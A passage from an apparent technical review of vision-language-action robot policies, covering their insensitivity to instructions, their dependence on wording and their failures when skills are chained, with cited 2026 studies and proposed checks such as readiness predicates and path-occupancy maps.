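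If a planner asks for something impossible and the call fails, it may plan as if the kitchen were unchanged, even though the robot has moved the bowl. A postcondition check would report the failure but might not report that the bowl had moved.

A simple explanation is that the training data contain no examples in which the right response is to do nothing. Every demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some developers also delete the moments when the robot stands still. Jang and colleagues tried three remedies.

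The simplest fix tested was to put "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction. It made no checkpoint hold still, and three completed more unrequested tasks than before. SmolVLA's success rate on its ordinary instructions fell from 75.5 to 1 per cent. The researchers tried only one phrasing, but the policies evidently treated the sentence as another task description.

Another remedy was a gate that compares the first movements a policy predicts for the instruction with those it predicts for an empty string. If the difference is no larger than the policy's usual random variation, the gate holds the arm still. With five checkpoints, it stopped the robot in at least 96 per cent of runs with empty, neutral or nonsense text, and wrongly blocked at most 5 per cent of real instructions. With π0.5, it blocked 22 per cent of real instructions and let 34 per cent of the nonsense through.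 Jang and colleagues did not test the gate on impossible instructions. It would probably do poorly on them, because it detects whether the words change the first movement, and an impossible instruction such as "eat the cream cheese" may well change it.

They also retrained GR00T after replacing 15 per cent of the instructions with empty, neutral or random text, for which the correct action was to hold still. The three checkpoints completed no task in 1,800 runs with such text, although with two of them the arm often drifted more than 5 centimetres. When the instruction named an absent object, however, all three began to act every time and completed some task in 66 to 70 per cent of runs. The checkpoints had learned to recognise text that is not an instruction, but not to check whether the scene allows the task.

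These results come from simulations of one kitchen, and the result for impossible actions rests on two checkpoints with the same architecture. Still, they give no reason to expect a policy to enforce its own precondition. A component above the policy has to do so, and the planner is unreliable for this. Jang and colleagues cite a finding from *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) that planners accept instructions with false premises, one of the paper's eight categories of instructions that a robot should decline. Other categories include missing objects and physical impossibility. A separate program that tests the precondition before each call, like the hooks in Thea, is safer.

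### When the layout gives the task away

In Jang and colleagues' kitchen, a valid instruction determined which task the robot carried out, but instructions have far less influence when the robot can infer the task from the scene. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, ran the open VLA OpenVLA-OFT 21,350 times on three LIBERO suites that differ in how much the scene reveals about the task. The ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal share one scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. In LIBERO-Object, the robot puts a grocery item into a basket, and each target item has its own set of other groceries around it. The tasks in LIBERO-Spatial all have the same goal and differ only in where the objects start.

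Xie and Alanwar set up the scene for one task, gave the policy the instruction for another task possible in the same scene, and recorded which task it completed first. On LIBERO-Goal, it completed the instructed task in 97 per cent of 450 runs. On LIBERO-Object, it did so in at most 1 per cent of runs. In nearly all the other runs, it fetched the item that usually went with that layout, even though the instructed item was in full view.

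They also restored the matching instructions and then degraded them step by step, down to random letters and an empty string. With unreadable instructions, success on LIBERO-Object stayed at 97 to 100 per cent. With unreadable instructions, a single checkpoint trained on all the suites scored 100 per cent on LIBERO-Object, 82 to 86 per cent on LIBERO-Spatial and 10 per cent on LIBERO-Goal.

A policy can get a perfect score with gibberish instructions if the scene alone identifies the task. Suppose that in training, a tin of soup surrounded by a particular set of groceries always appeared with a demonstration of putting the soup in the basket. A policy that recognises the surroundings can repeat that movement without using the instruction. A score of 100 per cent on such a suite is equally consistent with a policy that follows instructions and one that ignores them. In a skill library, the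 second policy would have a parameter with no effect. The call `pick_up(ketchup)` would pass every check on names and types, but the arm would pick up the soup.

π0.5 behaved differently in a further 5,400 runs. On LIBERO-Object, it completed the instructed task in 28 per cent of runs with conflicting instructions, the scene's usual task in 30 per cent, and neither in 42 per cent. Unreadable instructions reduced its success to between 62 and 72 per cent. The words had some influence on π0.5, but not enough to override the layout reliably.

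Other groups have found the same fault, including on real robots. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 and GR00T in six physical scenes, changing only the object named in the instruction. π0.5 went for the newly named object in 10.8 per cent of trials and for the original one in 80.8 per cent. For GR00T, the figures were 4.2 and 94.2 per cent. Yet a simple classifier trained on the policies' internal activity could identify the newly named object with high accuracy, so the policies had encoded the new word even though it had little effect on their choice of movement. A monitor that reads a policy's internal state could therefore report the right target while the arm reaches for the wrong one.

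Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, showed how strongly a familiar object affects where the arm moves. They gave three VLAs unfamiliar but feasible instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes, and the average success rate was 20 per cent. When they removed the object that the robot had learned to handle in each scene, the rate rose to 40 per cent with the same instructions.

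All this limits what a benchmark score can show about a contract. In *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 105 papers on language in robots and similar agents, and warn against crediting language with a whole system's success. To attribute success to the instruction, an experimenter has to change the instruction and see whether the behaviour changes.

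*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study of self-driving cars, offers a good model for such a test. It puts a car in the same situation twice with two incompatible instructions, such as turning left and going straight on, and credits the pair only if the car carries out both. A car that always turns left gets half marks for single instructions and zero for pairs. Among the main systems tested in simulation, 93.2 per cent of successful runs had no matching success under the other instruction. A comparable test for `pick_up` would put several objects on a table and ask for each in turn, starting from the same arrangement each time.

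### When the wording changes

A policy that does respond to its instruction can depend too much on the exact wording. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, looked for pairs of phrases that differed by one edit and produced different success rates. They ran each phrase in simulation, at least 72 times with π0, an earlier model from the makers of π0.5, and 50 times with π0.5. π0.5 turned on a stove every time when the instruction was "switch on the stove", but only 2 per cent of the time when it was "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points for π0 and by 56 for π0.5. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised π0's success rate by 44 points.

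Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Watts and Cui compared 426 pairs of phrases for π0.5 without correcting for the number of comparisons, and they calculate that about 21 would have looked significant by chance. But chance cannot plausibly explain a drop from 100 to 2 per cent. Watts and Cui also discarded cases in which the worse-performing phrase could have referred to more than one object in the scene.

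π0.5 was sensitive to wording mainly on tasks from its training. When Watts and Cui gave it convoluted versions of the instructions for those tasks, its success rate fell from 97 to 47 per cent. On tasks outside the training set, it succeeded 52 per cent of the time with the standard instruction and 48 per cent with a convoluted one, a difference too small to measure reliably. Watts and Cui suggest that the policy responds to language only where it has been trained to.

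A policy that performs equally well when its instruction is reworded may be ignoring the instruction. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), paraphrasing the instruction reduced π0.5's success by about 19 per cent on one-armed tasks but barely changed the success of ACT, an older type of imitation policy. The researchers suspect that ACT doesn't use the instruction at all.

Watts and Cui's remedy is to rewrite each request in words the policy handles well. They measured π0's performance on 5,453 task-phrase combinations, using simulated runs where possible and prediction errors on recorded demonstrations elsewhere. A language model condensed the results into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" instead of "dish". Another model applied the rules once to each new instruction before the robot moved, and the policy stayed the same.

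The rewriting recovered part of the loss. With Claude doing the rewriting, π0's success rate rose from 23–26 per cent to about 28–31 per cent on 12 tasks that had not been used to derive the rules. With a separate set of rules for π0.5, success rose from 93.6 to 97.8 per cent on tasks from its training and did not change on other tasks. Watts and Cui also searched for the best phrase for each task, which brought π0.5 to 99 per cent on the training tasks and 66 per cent on the others, so about a third of runs on unfamiliar tasks failed even with the best wording they found.

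The rules are unstated terms of the contract, and they matter most when a planner writes its own commands for a VLA, as in Hi Robot. If a tool always passes the same tested sentence to its policy, the planner can describe the task in any way. But the effect of wording sometimes depends on the scene, so a fixed sentence has to be tested in more than one. Adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised π0's success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another.

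People's requests create a further problem because they leave out steps. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 students videos of 15 robot tasks and asked how they would request the same result from another person. The 750 replies averaged 9.1 words for one-step tasks and 15.8 words for tasks with three or more steps. The students mentioned every step separately in the one-step tasks, but in the longest tasks they distinguished about a fifth as many actions as the task required.

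Xu and Wu then generated instructions that left out particular kinds of information and tested them on 120 simulated tasks, with ten runs for each combination of task and instruction. They tested three policies, and the table gives the results for π0.5, which did best overall.

| What the instruction contains | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Action, object and destination, all named | "Pick up the banana and place it in the bowl" | 38.0% |
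| The same, but described instead of named | "Put the yellow fruit in the container" | 35.2% |
| The desired outcome, without the action | "The banana should be in the bowl" | 33.5% |
| An action, with objects or destinations missing | "Put the banana away" | 26.9% |
| Only the user's purpose | "I want to clear the table" | 22.8% |

The policy performed fairly well when it had to identify an object from a description, but much worse when it had to infer what the user wanted. On tasks whose steps could be combined into one phrase, combined instructions such as "put all the yellow objects in the left bin" succeeded 10.4 percentage points less often than instructions that listed every movement.

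These results support putting a planner above the VLA, since a planner can turn "clear the table" into named objects and separate steps. When Xu and Wu sent fully specified steps one at a time instead of in a single prompt, success with the policy π0-FAST rose from 8.2 to 19.5 per cent. But π0.5 failed in 62 per cent of runs even with complete instructions, so most of its failures on these tasks had some cause other than missing information. One such cause is the arm's position after the previous step, which is part of the problem of running skills in sequence.

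### Why imitation can succeed without the words

Developers train most VLAs by imitation, adjusting the network until the movements it predicts closely match a demonstrator's. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, explain how this can produce a policy that disregards language:

1. An operator records the same task many times in one scene, because this is the quickest way to collect data.
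2. If every scene goes with one instruction, the image is enough to predict the instruction.
3. The instruction then adds nothing to the image as a guide to the correct movement.
4. A policy that uses only the image can match the demonstrations as well as one that also reads, so training gives it no reason to read.
5. When someone later gives a new instruction in a familiar scene, the policy repeats the movement that went with the scene.

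Lian and colleagues express the third step as an inequality from information theory:

> I(instruction; action | image) ≤ H(instruction | image)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. The left-hand side is how much the instruction can add to what the image reveals about the action. If a kitchen table appears only with the instruction "pick up the cup", no uncertainty remains, so both sides are zero. If half the recordings at that table have the instruction "pick up the cup" and half have "pick up the towel", the right-hand side is one bit, just enough for the instruction to determine which object to pick up.

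Even varied recordings contain far more images than sentences. The LIBERO-Goal data that Xie and Alanwar used for further training contain 52,042 images from 428 demonstrations. Each demonstration has about 120 images on average and one instruction, drawn from a list of ten.

To test the explanation, Lian and colleagues trained a policy without instructions and compared it with an ordinary one on the same tasks.

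| LIBERO suite | Trained with instructions | Trained on images only |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The image-only policy did well on the three suites where each scene has one task and failed on LIBERO-Goal, where one scene has ten. In those three suites, then, a policy can infer the task from the scene without using the instruction. The experiments with conflicting instructions show that some ordinary policies do this, which the image-only result alone doesn't prove.

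The evidence from larger and more varied datasets is weaker. On two collections of real robot recordings, the image-only policy had a prediction error of 0.13, against 0.08 for the policy with instructions. The error was more than 50% higher without language, so the instructions must have carried useful information, although Lian and colleagues call the two results comparable.

Xie and Alanwar tried to induce the shortcut and failed. They trained a policy further on LIBERO-Goal with a coloured square in the corner of every image, using a different colour for each task. The square identified the task perfectly, so if the explanation is right, the policy might use it and stop following the instruction. But when the square and the instruction conflicted, the policy followed the instruction in 92 per cent of runs, against 93 per cent for a policy trained without squares. When the instruction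 was unreadable, it completed the task indicated by the square in only 7 to 8 per cent of runs.

Xie and Alanwar think the base model could already use instructions well enough to fit the data, so it never had to learn the colours during training. On this account, a predictable scene makes the instruction unnecessary, but whether the policy ignores it depends on which input the network can use most easily. Its vision component already represents a layout of groceries well, whereas a small coloured square had to be learned from scratch.

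### Do better data or larger models close the gap?

These faults may come from small models and narrow datasets, and may fade as both improve. Some results support this. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026), rewording an object's name greatly lowered the success rates of SmolVLA and the original OpenVLA, but π0.5 and another model, VLA-JEPA, stayed within 5 percentage points of their usual scores. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) covers ten models on a benchmark that adds irrelevant text to most instructions. Removing the text raised the success rates of two SmolVLA models by up to 51.7 points and changed the other eight models' rates by no more than 8.2 points.

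However, a policy that paid little attention to the instruction would also get stable scores. LIBERO-Goal is more informative because the robot needs the instruction to know which task to do. According to *CoBoVLA* (2026), models that score 97 to 99 per cent on the standard instructions there drop to between 46 and 76 per cent on a large set of paraphrases. Larger models do better in some of these comparisons, but design may matter as much. Xiaomi-Robotics-0, with 4.7 billion parameters, lost 22.8 points, while CoBoVLA, which has 0.25 billion parameters and separates the interpretation of language from the control of movement, lost 10.3. The comparison is a little uneven because CoBoVLA's results come from one run per paraphrase, whereas the earlier results are averages over five runs.

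Training on more varied wording also helps but doesn't solve the problem. Watts and Cui's π0 checkpoint had already been trained on rephrased instructions. They measured that this improved its success on naturally worded requests by a fifth, but the swings of up to 61 points still occurred.

Changes to the training method have had larger effects. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first train the movement-producing part of the network on images alone, then add language. They argue that this part otherwise starts from random values, learns the visual shortcut and damages the language abilities of the model it is attached to. In their hardest test, they replaced the object in a familiar instruction with another object from the same scene. π0 never succeeded, and π0.5 succeeded in at most 1 per cent of runs on any suite. The best version of APT succeeded in 62 per cent of runs on the Spatial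 suite but 12 to 20 per cent on the other three.

LangForce, Lian and colleagues' remedy, trains a policy by rewarding actions from which one could infer the instruction. Xu and colleagues found that it did better than π0.5 on new instructions, scoring 10 to 48 per cent, but worse when they kept the instruction the same and moved the objects. A policy can evidently rely too much on the instruction as well as too little.

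Fang and colleagues strengthen the influence of the instruction without retraining the VLA. Their method obtains one prediction with the instruction and one without it, and exaggerates the difference:

> action = action without words + ω × (action with words − action without words)

Setting ω above 1 pushes the movement further in the direction the words suggest. π0.5's success rate on unfamiliar instructions rose from 13.2 to 21.7 per cent when a separately trained image-only policy supplied the prediction without words. The method can only amplify the words' existing influence. If the words make no difference to the predicted movement, the bracket is zero and ω has no effect.

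The strongest evidence that better data would help comes from LIBERO-Goal. Policies trained on ten tasks in one scene can switch between them on request, so recording several tasks in every scene is a sensible precaution. But this doesn't show that the policies can follow new instructions. In Xie and Alanwar's runs on that suite, π0.5 followed a conflicting instruction 97 per cent of the time when the instruction was one of the ten from training. It never succeeded when Xu and colleagues created a new task in the same kitchen by putting a different object into the instruction. In that kitchen, the sentences worked as labels for ten learned behaviours. A planner can use such labels safely if it keeps to the list, but describing a skill as "pick up any named object" implies that it also works for instructions outside the list.

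None of these experiments included Gemini Robotics 2.5, so they don't show how far the newest commercial models share the problem. But more of the usual demonstrations are unlikely to teach any model to refuse impossible tasks, because they all show a robot carrying out a possible task.

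## Why skills that work singly fail in sequence

A policy that follows its instruction can still fail because of where the previous skill left the robot. A skill is trained from starting states that occurred in human demonstrations, but in a plan it starts from whatever state the robot and its surroundings are in at the handoff between skills. The arm may be outstretched, a drawer may be open, or a cup may no longer be in view. Tests of single skills rarely cover such states, so a robot may pass every test and still be unable to complete a task that requires several skills, such as clearing a table.

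### The condition for joining two skills

*Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2021) defines two sets of states for every skill. The initiation set contains the states from which the skill succeeds, and the termination set contains the states in which its successful runs end. Two skills work in sequence if the termination set of the first lies inside the initiation set of the second. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), work from 1999 popularised the image of each policy as a funnel that takes many ordinary states to a few desired ones. In this image, the narrow end of one funnel has to sit inside the wide end of the next.

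Written contracts are supposed to guarantee this, by the same logic as Hoare's rule of composition. For two skills with postcondition Q₁ and precondition P₂, the full chain of requirements is:

> states where skill 1 ends ⊆ states where Q₁ holds ⊆ states where P₂ holds ⊆ states from which skill 2 succeeds

A planner can compare Q₁ with P₂ because it can read both, but it can't tell whether P₂ lists everything the second policy needs.

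Suppose the planner calls `move_to(cup)` and then `pick_up_from(cup, table)`. The first contract guarantees that the robot will be at the table with the cup in view, and the second requires a visible cup and an empty gripper. The robot stops a metre from the cup, but its arm reaches only 70 centimetres, so the gripper closes short of the cup even though both contracts appear satisfied. Adding `reachable(cup)` to the precondition would catch this failure, but not one where the robot stops within reach in a posture that the grasping policy never encountered in training.

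In *ManiUnit*, Wei, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such differences in BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark of household activities. They ran skills from states in successful demonstrations, then from the same states after moving the robot's base or the joints of its arms or torso. They rejected any change that broke a precondition, so the contract would have permitted the call in every case. A robot about to put something down, for example, still had the object in its gripper. Across seven types of skill, π0.5 succeeded 80.0 per cent of the time from the demonstrated states, 65.8 per cent with the base moved and 53.0 per cent with the joints moved.

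### Ten household tasks

The most detailed study of handoffs between VLA skills appeared in July 2026. Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, trained versions of π0.5 on segments of BEHAVIOR-1K demonstrations to provide nine skills, including `move_to`, `pick_up_from`, `place_in` and `open_door`. An agent then combined them to carry out household tasks. It represented each call as a contract with six parts:

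> (name, arguments, prompt, step budget, checking interval, postcondition)

The prompt is the sentence the policy receives, and the budget is 800 simulator steps for most skills. The contract has no precondition, so anything the next skill requires has to go into the current skill's postcondition.

Every 200 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model, checked images from the robot's head and both wrists to determine whether the postcondition held. If the answer was yes with a confidence above 0.6, the agent moved on. Otherwise the skill kept running. If its budget ran out before a check passed, the agent tried again or changed the plan.

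Rui and colleagues first tested the skills singly, restoring the simulator to the start of a demonstrated segment each time. People reviewed the verifier's decisions. `move_to` succeeded in 27 of 35 runs, `pick_up_from` in 28 of 29 and `place_in` in 11 of 13. They then ran the same policies in sequence on ten tasks, three times each, with different starting arrangements. In the round they report in detail, the robot solved one task, turning on a radio. To measure partial progress, one person watched the videos and recorded how much of a reference plan the robot had completed, which averaged 19.5 per cent over all thirty runs.

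| Task | Steps in reference plan | Mean progress, three runs | Attempts recorded as successes, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on radio | 4 | 50.0% | 3 of 5 |
| Make microwave popcorn | 8 | 45.8% | 9 of 14 |
| Move boxes to storage | 10 | 30.0% | 13 of 44 |
| Pick up trash | 12 | 22.2% | 9 of 20 |
| Put shoes on rack | 14 | 11.9% | 3 of 22 |
| Bring in wood | 13 | 10.3% | 15 of 16 |
| Cook hot dogs | 13 | 10.3% | 15 of 28 |
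| Set mousetraps | 12 | 8.3% | 9 of 27 |
| Freeze pies | 26 | 6.4% | 15 of 33 |
| Hide Easter eggs | 12 | 0.0% | 9 of 23 |

The researchers sorted 130 failed attempts by cause, using the verifier's reasons. In 58, the robot was at the object but failed at the action: 31 grasps did not close or hold, 15 handles or switches did not move, and 12 objects were put down in the wrong position. In 37, the target was out of view or the robot had gone to the wrong object. In the other 35, the robot had stopped too far away for the next skill to start.

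Rui and colleagues regard all 130 cases as failures to carry over an ability that the policies had shown in isolation, but the labels don't fully support this. Only the 35 cases of stopping short (27 per cent) directly describe a robot that was not ready for its next skill. Adding every case of a lost or mistaken target brings the share to 55 per cent. A failed grasp might also result from a bad starting position, but the label doesn't show whether it did.

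One experiment changed only the verifier's criterion for `move_to`, from requiring the robot to reach the target's area to requiring it to get within arm's reach. The stricter criterion raised the number of `move_to` attempts from 74 to 99 and the number of readiness failures from 23 to 35. Under it, the robot also solved the radio task, where the switch worked only after the robot had driven closer. Readiness failures rose partly because a stricter test fails more attempts. The number of failures at the object is more informative, and it hardly changed, falling from 61 to 58. If distance had been the main reason for failed grasps, that number should have fallen further. But with one run per task in each version, the comparison can't exclude a moderate effect.

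Because the diagnosis depends on the verifier, two of the researchers judged a sample of cases without knowing what it had decided. They agreed on 21 rejections that they could assess, and found that 20 of them were real failures. This suggests that most of the failures reported in the study were real, but the reported audit doesn't cover acceptances, where Thea's evaluator made all its mistakes.

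The table suggests that this verifier also accepted failed attempts. In "Bring in wood", the system recorded 15 of 16 attempts as successes, but the progress score implies that the robot completed only four steps of the reference plan across all three runs. In "Hide Easter eggs", it recorded nine successes, but the person watching found no completed step in any run. Some of the recorded successes may be real, because the progress score gives no credit for alternative plans, and a robot can reach the same place several times. But the system called the verifier only ten times in "Bring in wood", so at least five of the 15 successes there had no separate check.

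### How much of the failure comes from handoffs?

Long tasks can fail without any handoff problem, simply because small chances of failure accumulate. To carry one object to a container, the robot has to drive to it, pick it up, drive to the container and put it in. With the success rates from the single-skill tests, the chance of completing all four steps is:

> 27/35 × 28/29 × 27/35 × 11/13 ≈ 0.49

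The chance of success for three objects in a row is about 11 per cent, so a low number of solved tasks is weak evidence that the skills interfere with each other.

This calculation assumes one attempt at each step, but the agent could retry. If every step had a second attempt with the same chance of success, the robot would deliver one object 88 per cent of the time and all three 67 per cent. "Pick up trash" has twelve steps, and the robot never completed more than three in any run. Accumulated failures are unlikely to explain that if the single-skill rates are right and retries succeed as often as first attempts.

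Comparing success per attempt avoids the problem that longer sequences have more chances to fail. The skills succeeded in 90 of 104 attempts (87 per cent) when tested singly and in 100 of 232 attempts (43 per cent) in sequence. The mix of skills differed, with `move_to`, one of the weaker ones, making up 99 of the 232. But the lowest rate in single tests was 67 per cent, for `close_door`, so a different mix of the skills tested singly could not alone lower the average to 43 per cent. However, two of the nine skills had no single test, and some of the others had as few as six runs, so their true rates may be much lower.

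Retries make the comparison harder to interpret. A robot stuck in one place adds a failure every time it tries again, and moving boxes accounts for 31 of the 132 recorded failures. The criteria for success also differed, because people reviewed the single-skill results, while the results in sequence came from the system's own record. If the verifier accepted attempts that had failed, the true success rate in sequence is below 43 per cent and the gap is larger.

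The single-skill rates may also be too high. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Skill*, tested π0.5 from clean starting states on all 50 household tasks in their dataset and judged success from the simulator's record. It completed 48.4 per cent of the skills in an average task, and picking things up was among its weakest skills. At that rate, a four-step plan would succeed about 5 per cent of the time even with perfect handoffs. The two studies differ in that Rui and colleagues trained separate versions of π0.5 for groups of skills and selected a small set of tasks, whereas Ma and colleagues used one policy for 34 types of skill. Still, the score of 28 out of 29 for picking things up evidently does not describe π0.5 in general.

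A skill's success rate may also depend on the task it is part of. Ma and colleagues tested a version of π0.5 that received the name of the whole task as its instruction. It succeeded in opening a door 9 per cent of the time when making popcorn and 78 per cent when cooking hot dogs. A single `open_door` entry in a planner's skill library would not show this difference.

A direct test has to keep the skill and the scene fixed and change only what the previous skill left behind. Rui and colleagues could not do this because their set-up could not restore a clean state midway through a task. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (*VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*, 2026) ran such a test in LIBERO-Goal, the simulated kitchen with ten tasks. They ran π0.5 through ten handoffs for each of 64 ordered pairs of skills that act on different objects. They saved the state at every handoff and replayed the second skill from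 it under different conditions.

| State at the start of the second skill | Success |
|---|---|
| Exactly as the first skill left it | 14.2% |
| Arm returned to its starting pose | 82.8% |
| Arm returned, displaced objects hidden from the camera | 84.5% |
| Arm returned, displaced objects put back | 92.8% |
| Skill run alone from a clean start | 98.0% |

These results are much stronger evidence for a handoff problem than the household study, since accumulated failures cannot explain a fall from 98.0 to 14.2 per cent in a single skill. They also separate the causes, and the arm's position accounts for about four-fifths of the loss. Returning the arm to its starting pose is easy to program, but no single pose would work as well in a house, where a mobile robot approaches every object from a different place.

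Most of the remaining loss came from collisions. When the first skill opened the middle drawer and the second pushed a plate, the arm hit the drawer in all ten runs, even after returning to its starting pose. Hiding the drawer from the camera made no difference, but when the drawer was closed, the second skill succeeded in all ten runs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policy repeats its usual path whether or not something is in the way. How much the open drawer affects the next skill depends on that path. With the same drawer open, five of the nine possible next skills succeeded at most four times out of ten, but three others succeeded at least nine times.

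### Making a skill's ending depend on the next skill

The agent in the household study treated `move_to` as finished when its postcondition held. Rui and colleagues propose to add a readiness predicate, a condition that depends on the skill that comes next:

> skill t is finished when φ(t) ∧ ρ(t, t+1)

Here φ is the skill's own postcondition, and ρ is true when the robot is ready for the next skill. Developers would write one template for each type of next skill, and the agent would fill in the objects.

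| Next skill | Readiness template |
|---|---|
| `pick_up_from(x, y)` | visible(x) ∧ graspReachable(x) |
| `open_door(a)` | visible(handleOrEdge(a)) ∧ manipReachable(a) |
| `place_in(x, c)` | held(x) ∧ containerReachable(c) ∧ openingPlausible(c) |

Rui and colleagues have not tested these templates. Their experiment used a simpler version of the arm's-reach rule, which they wrote into the postcondition of every `move_to`, regardless of what came next.

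The templates refer only to the next skill, so they amount to its preconditions, but a different part of the system has to make them true. If `graspReachable(cup)` is a precondition of the grasp and is false, the planner has to find a remedy. If it is instead part of the ending condition of `move_to` and is false, `move_to` has not finished and the robot keeps driving. In Meyer's terms, the duty moves from the client to the supplier of the previous step.

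The drawback is that developers can no longer write or test a skill's contract in isolation. Where `move_to(cup)` should end depends on whether the robot will next grasp the cup or open the cupboard behind it, so a single success rate no longer describes the skill. A library of nine skills has 81 ordered pairs, including each skill followed by itself, and adding a tenth gives each of the others a new condition to meet. The planner must also choose the next step before the current one ends, and if the plan then changes, the robot may not be ready for the new step.

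Another difficulty is that predicates such as graspReachable describe the policy as much as the scene. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, vision-language models judged from images or text whether the next skill would succeed. The best model, Qwen4-Max, rated nearly every skill unsafe after a drawer had been left open. Its input showed the drawer but gave no information about the path the arm would take.

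Zhang and colleagues measure that path instead. They run each skill alone, collect 37 to 89 successful runs, and divide the workspace into cubes one centimetre wide. For every cube they record how often the robot or the object it was carrying passed through:

> E(x) = successful runs that passed through cube x ÷ all successful runs

Before the skill starts, software checks whether anything that earlier skills moved now occupies a cube with a value of at least 0.05. If so, the robot clears the obstacle first. This requires one set of measurements per skill instead of one per pair of skills, because the skill follows the same path whichever skills ran before it.

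On 429 handoffs, a risk score based on these measurements ranked a successful handoff as safer than a failed one about 90 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for Qwen4-Max. In sequences of three or four skills, giving a language-model planner the measurements raised completion from 84.0 to 91.4 per cent. When the obstacle was an open drawer, asking the VLA π0.5 to close it worked in 1 of 280 attempts, whereas a short hand-written program succeeded 98.6 per cent of the time. All the experiments were in simulation. The measurements detect only obstacles, so a cup that is hard to grasp because it is lying on its side would pass the check.

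Developers who can retrain their skills may be able to enlarge the second skill's initiation set or shrink the first skill's termination set. Lee and colleagues explain that enlarging alone causes problems in long sequences, because a skill that accepts more starting states tends to finish in more varied states, which the next skill must then accept. Their method also rewards each skill for finishing in states that resemble good starts for the next one. In simulated furniture assembly, it raised success from 0 to 56 per cent for a chair and from 59 to 87 per cent for a table, compared with enlarging alone. The retrained skills are adapted to one sequence, so this remedy too gives up the independence that makes a library useful. *BOSS* (2025) adds that methods of this kind assume that developers can keep fine-tuning the policies.

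### Choosing parameters for the whole sequence

A skill sometimes has to do more than leave the robot ready for the next one. *Value-Informed Skill Chaining for Policy Learning of Long-Horizon Tasks with Surgical Robot* (2023) argues that a skill should end in a state that suits all the remaining skills, since small deviations can build up and cause a failure several steps later. *Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that takes these later skills into account. In its main example, a robot has to use a hook to pull a distant block within reach, pick up the block and put it on a rack. If the robot grips the hook in the wrong place, picking it up still satisfies the postcondition that the hook is in the gripper, but the hook can't reach the block.

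The planner needs more from each skill than a description. Every skill has parameters, such as where to grip an object or how far to pull it. It also has a Q-function, which estimates the probability of success for given parameters in a given state, and a dynamics model, which predicts the state afterwards. Planning then proceeds as follows:

1. A language model translates the instruction into goal predicates, such as on(block, rack), and proposes sequences of skills.
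2. For each sequence, the software tries many combinations of parameters and uses the dynamics models to predict the state after every skill.
3. It multiplies the estimated success probabilities along the predicted states and keeps the parameters with the highest product.
4. It discards plans that involve unfamiliar states, where the Q-functions can give misleadingly high values.
5. The robot carries out the most promising plan whose predicted states satisfy the goal.

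If no complete sequence passes, the planner adds the most promising single skill and asks the language model to continue from the predicted result.

Suppose gripping the hook in the middle succeeds with probability 0.98 but leaves only a 0.10 chance of pulling the block, whereas gripping it at the end succeeds with probability 0.90 and leaves a 0.85 chance. A planner that considers one skill at a time chooses the middle. The probability that both skills succeed is 0.098 with the middle grip and 0.765 with the end grip, so a planner that considers both chooses the end.

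*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) is a dissertation that covers this planner and STAP, the method behind steps 2 to 4. It explains why the objective is a product of the steps' success probabilities rather than a sum. Nine certain steps and one impossible step have the same sum as ten steps with probability 0.9, but the first plan always fails and the second succeeds about 35 per cent of the time. The dissertation also states a weaker condition for joining skills than Lee and colleagues do. The states in which one skill can end only have to overlap with those from which the next can start, because the planner can choose parameters that lead into the overlap. This avoids retraining the skills or rewriting one contract to suit another.

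In simulated tests on six tabletop tasks, with ten arrangements of each, Lin and colleagues report a success rate of 82 per cent for their planner, against 13 per cent for earlier language-based planners. On tasks where an early choice could make a later step impossible, their versions of SayCan and Inner Monologue completed 50 to 80 per cent of the subgoals but solved no more than 20 per cent of the runs, because they kept making progress until such a choice blocked them. Agia tested STAP on nine tasks of four to ten skills, with 100 arrangements of each and the sequence of skills already given. STAP matched another method on four tasks and beat it on two, although the other method was trained on each task and STAP's skills were not.

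This approach requires a much more demanding interface. The planner has to know the relevant objects and their positions in advance, and its result is only as good as the Q-functions and dynamics models. When a planner calls a VLA with a sentence, it usually can't specify where to grip the hook, and it has no estimate of the VLA's success or prediction of where the arm will end up. Agia lists the use of VLAs in this kind of planning as an open problem.

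Developers can control the start of each skill with less foresight. *LiLo-VLA* (2026) combines conventional motion planning with VLA skills that each handle one object, and it can recover from failures. It averaged 85 per cent success on eight real-world tasks of up to eight skills. To complete eight skills in a row that often, a robot must succeed at each skill about 98 per cent of the time, counting any retries.

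## Turning a written contract into conditions a machine can check

A program can evaluate readiness predicates, success estimates and obstacle checks, but a skill library usually starts from sentences. Somebody must decide which recordings of the robot satisfy "place the cup gently on the table" before a program can check a recording against that sentence.

### The policies that a contract allows

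Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, give that decision a precise form. They study contracts between two AI agents, such as a customer and a supplier who agree on payments and deliveries over several weeks, but their definition also suits a robot skill. They interpret a contract as a constraint C on complete runs, which equals 1 if the run keeps the contract and 0 if it doesn't, together with a permitted probability of violation, ε. The contract then picks out a set of policies:

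> compliant policies = { π : Pr[ C(run) = 1 under π ] ≥ 1 − ε }

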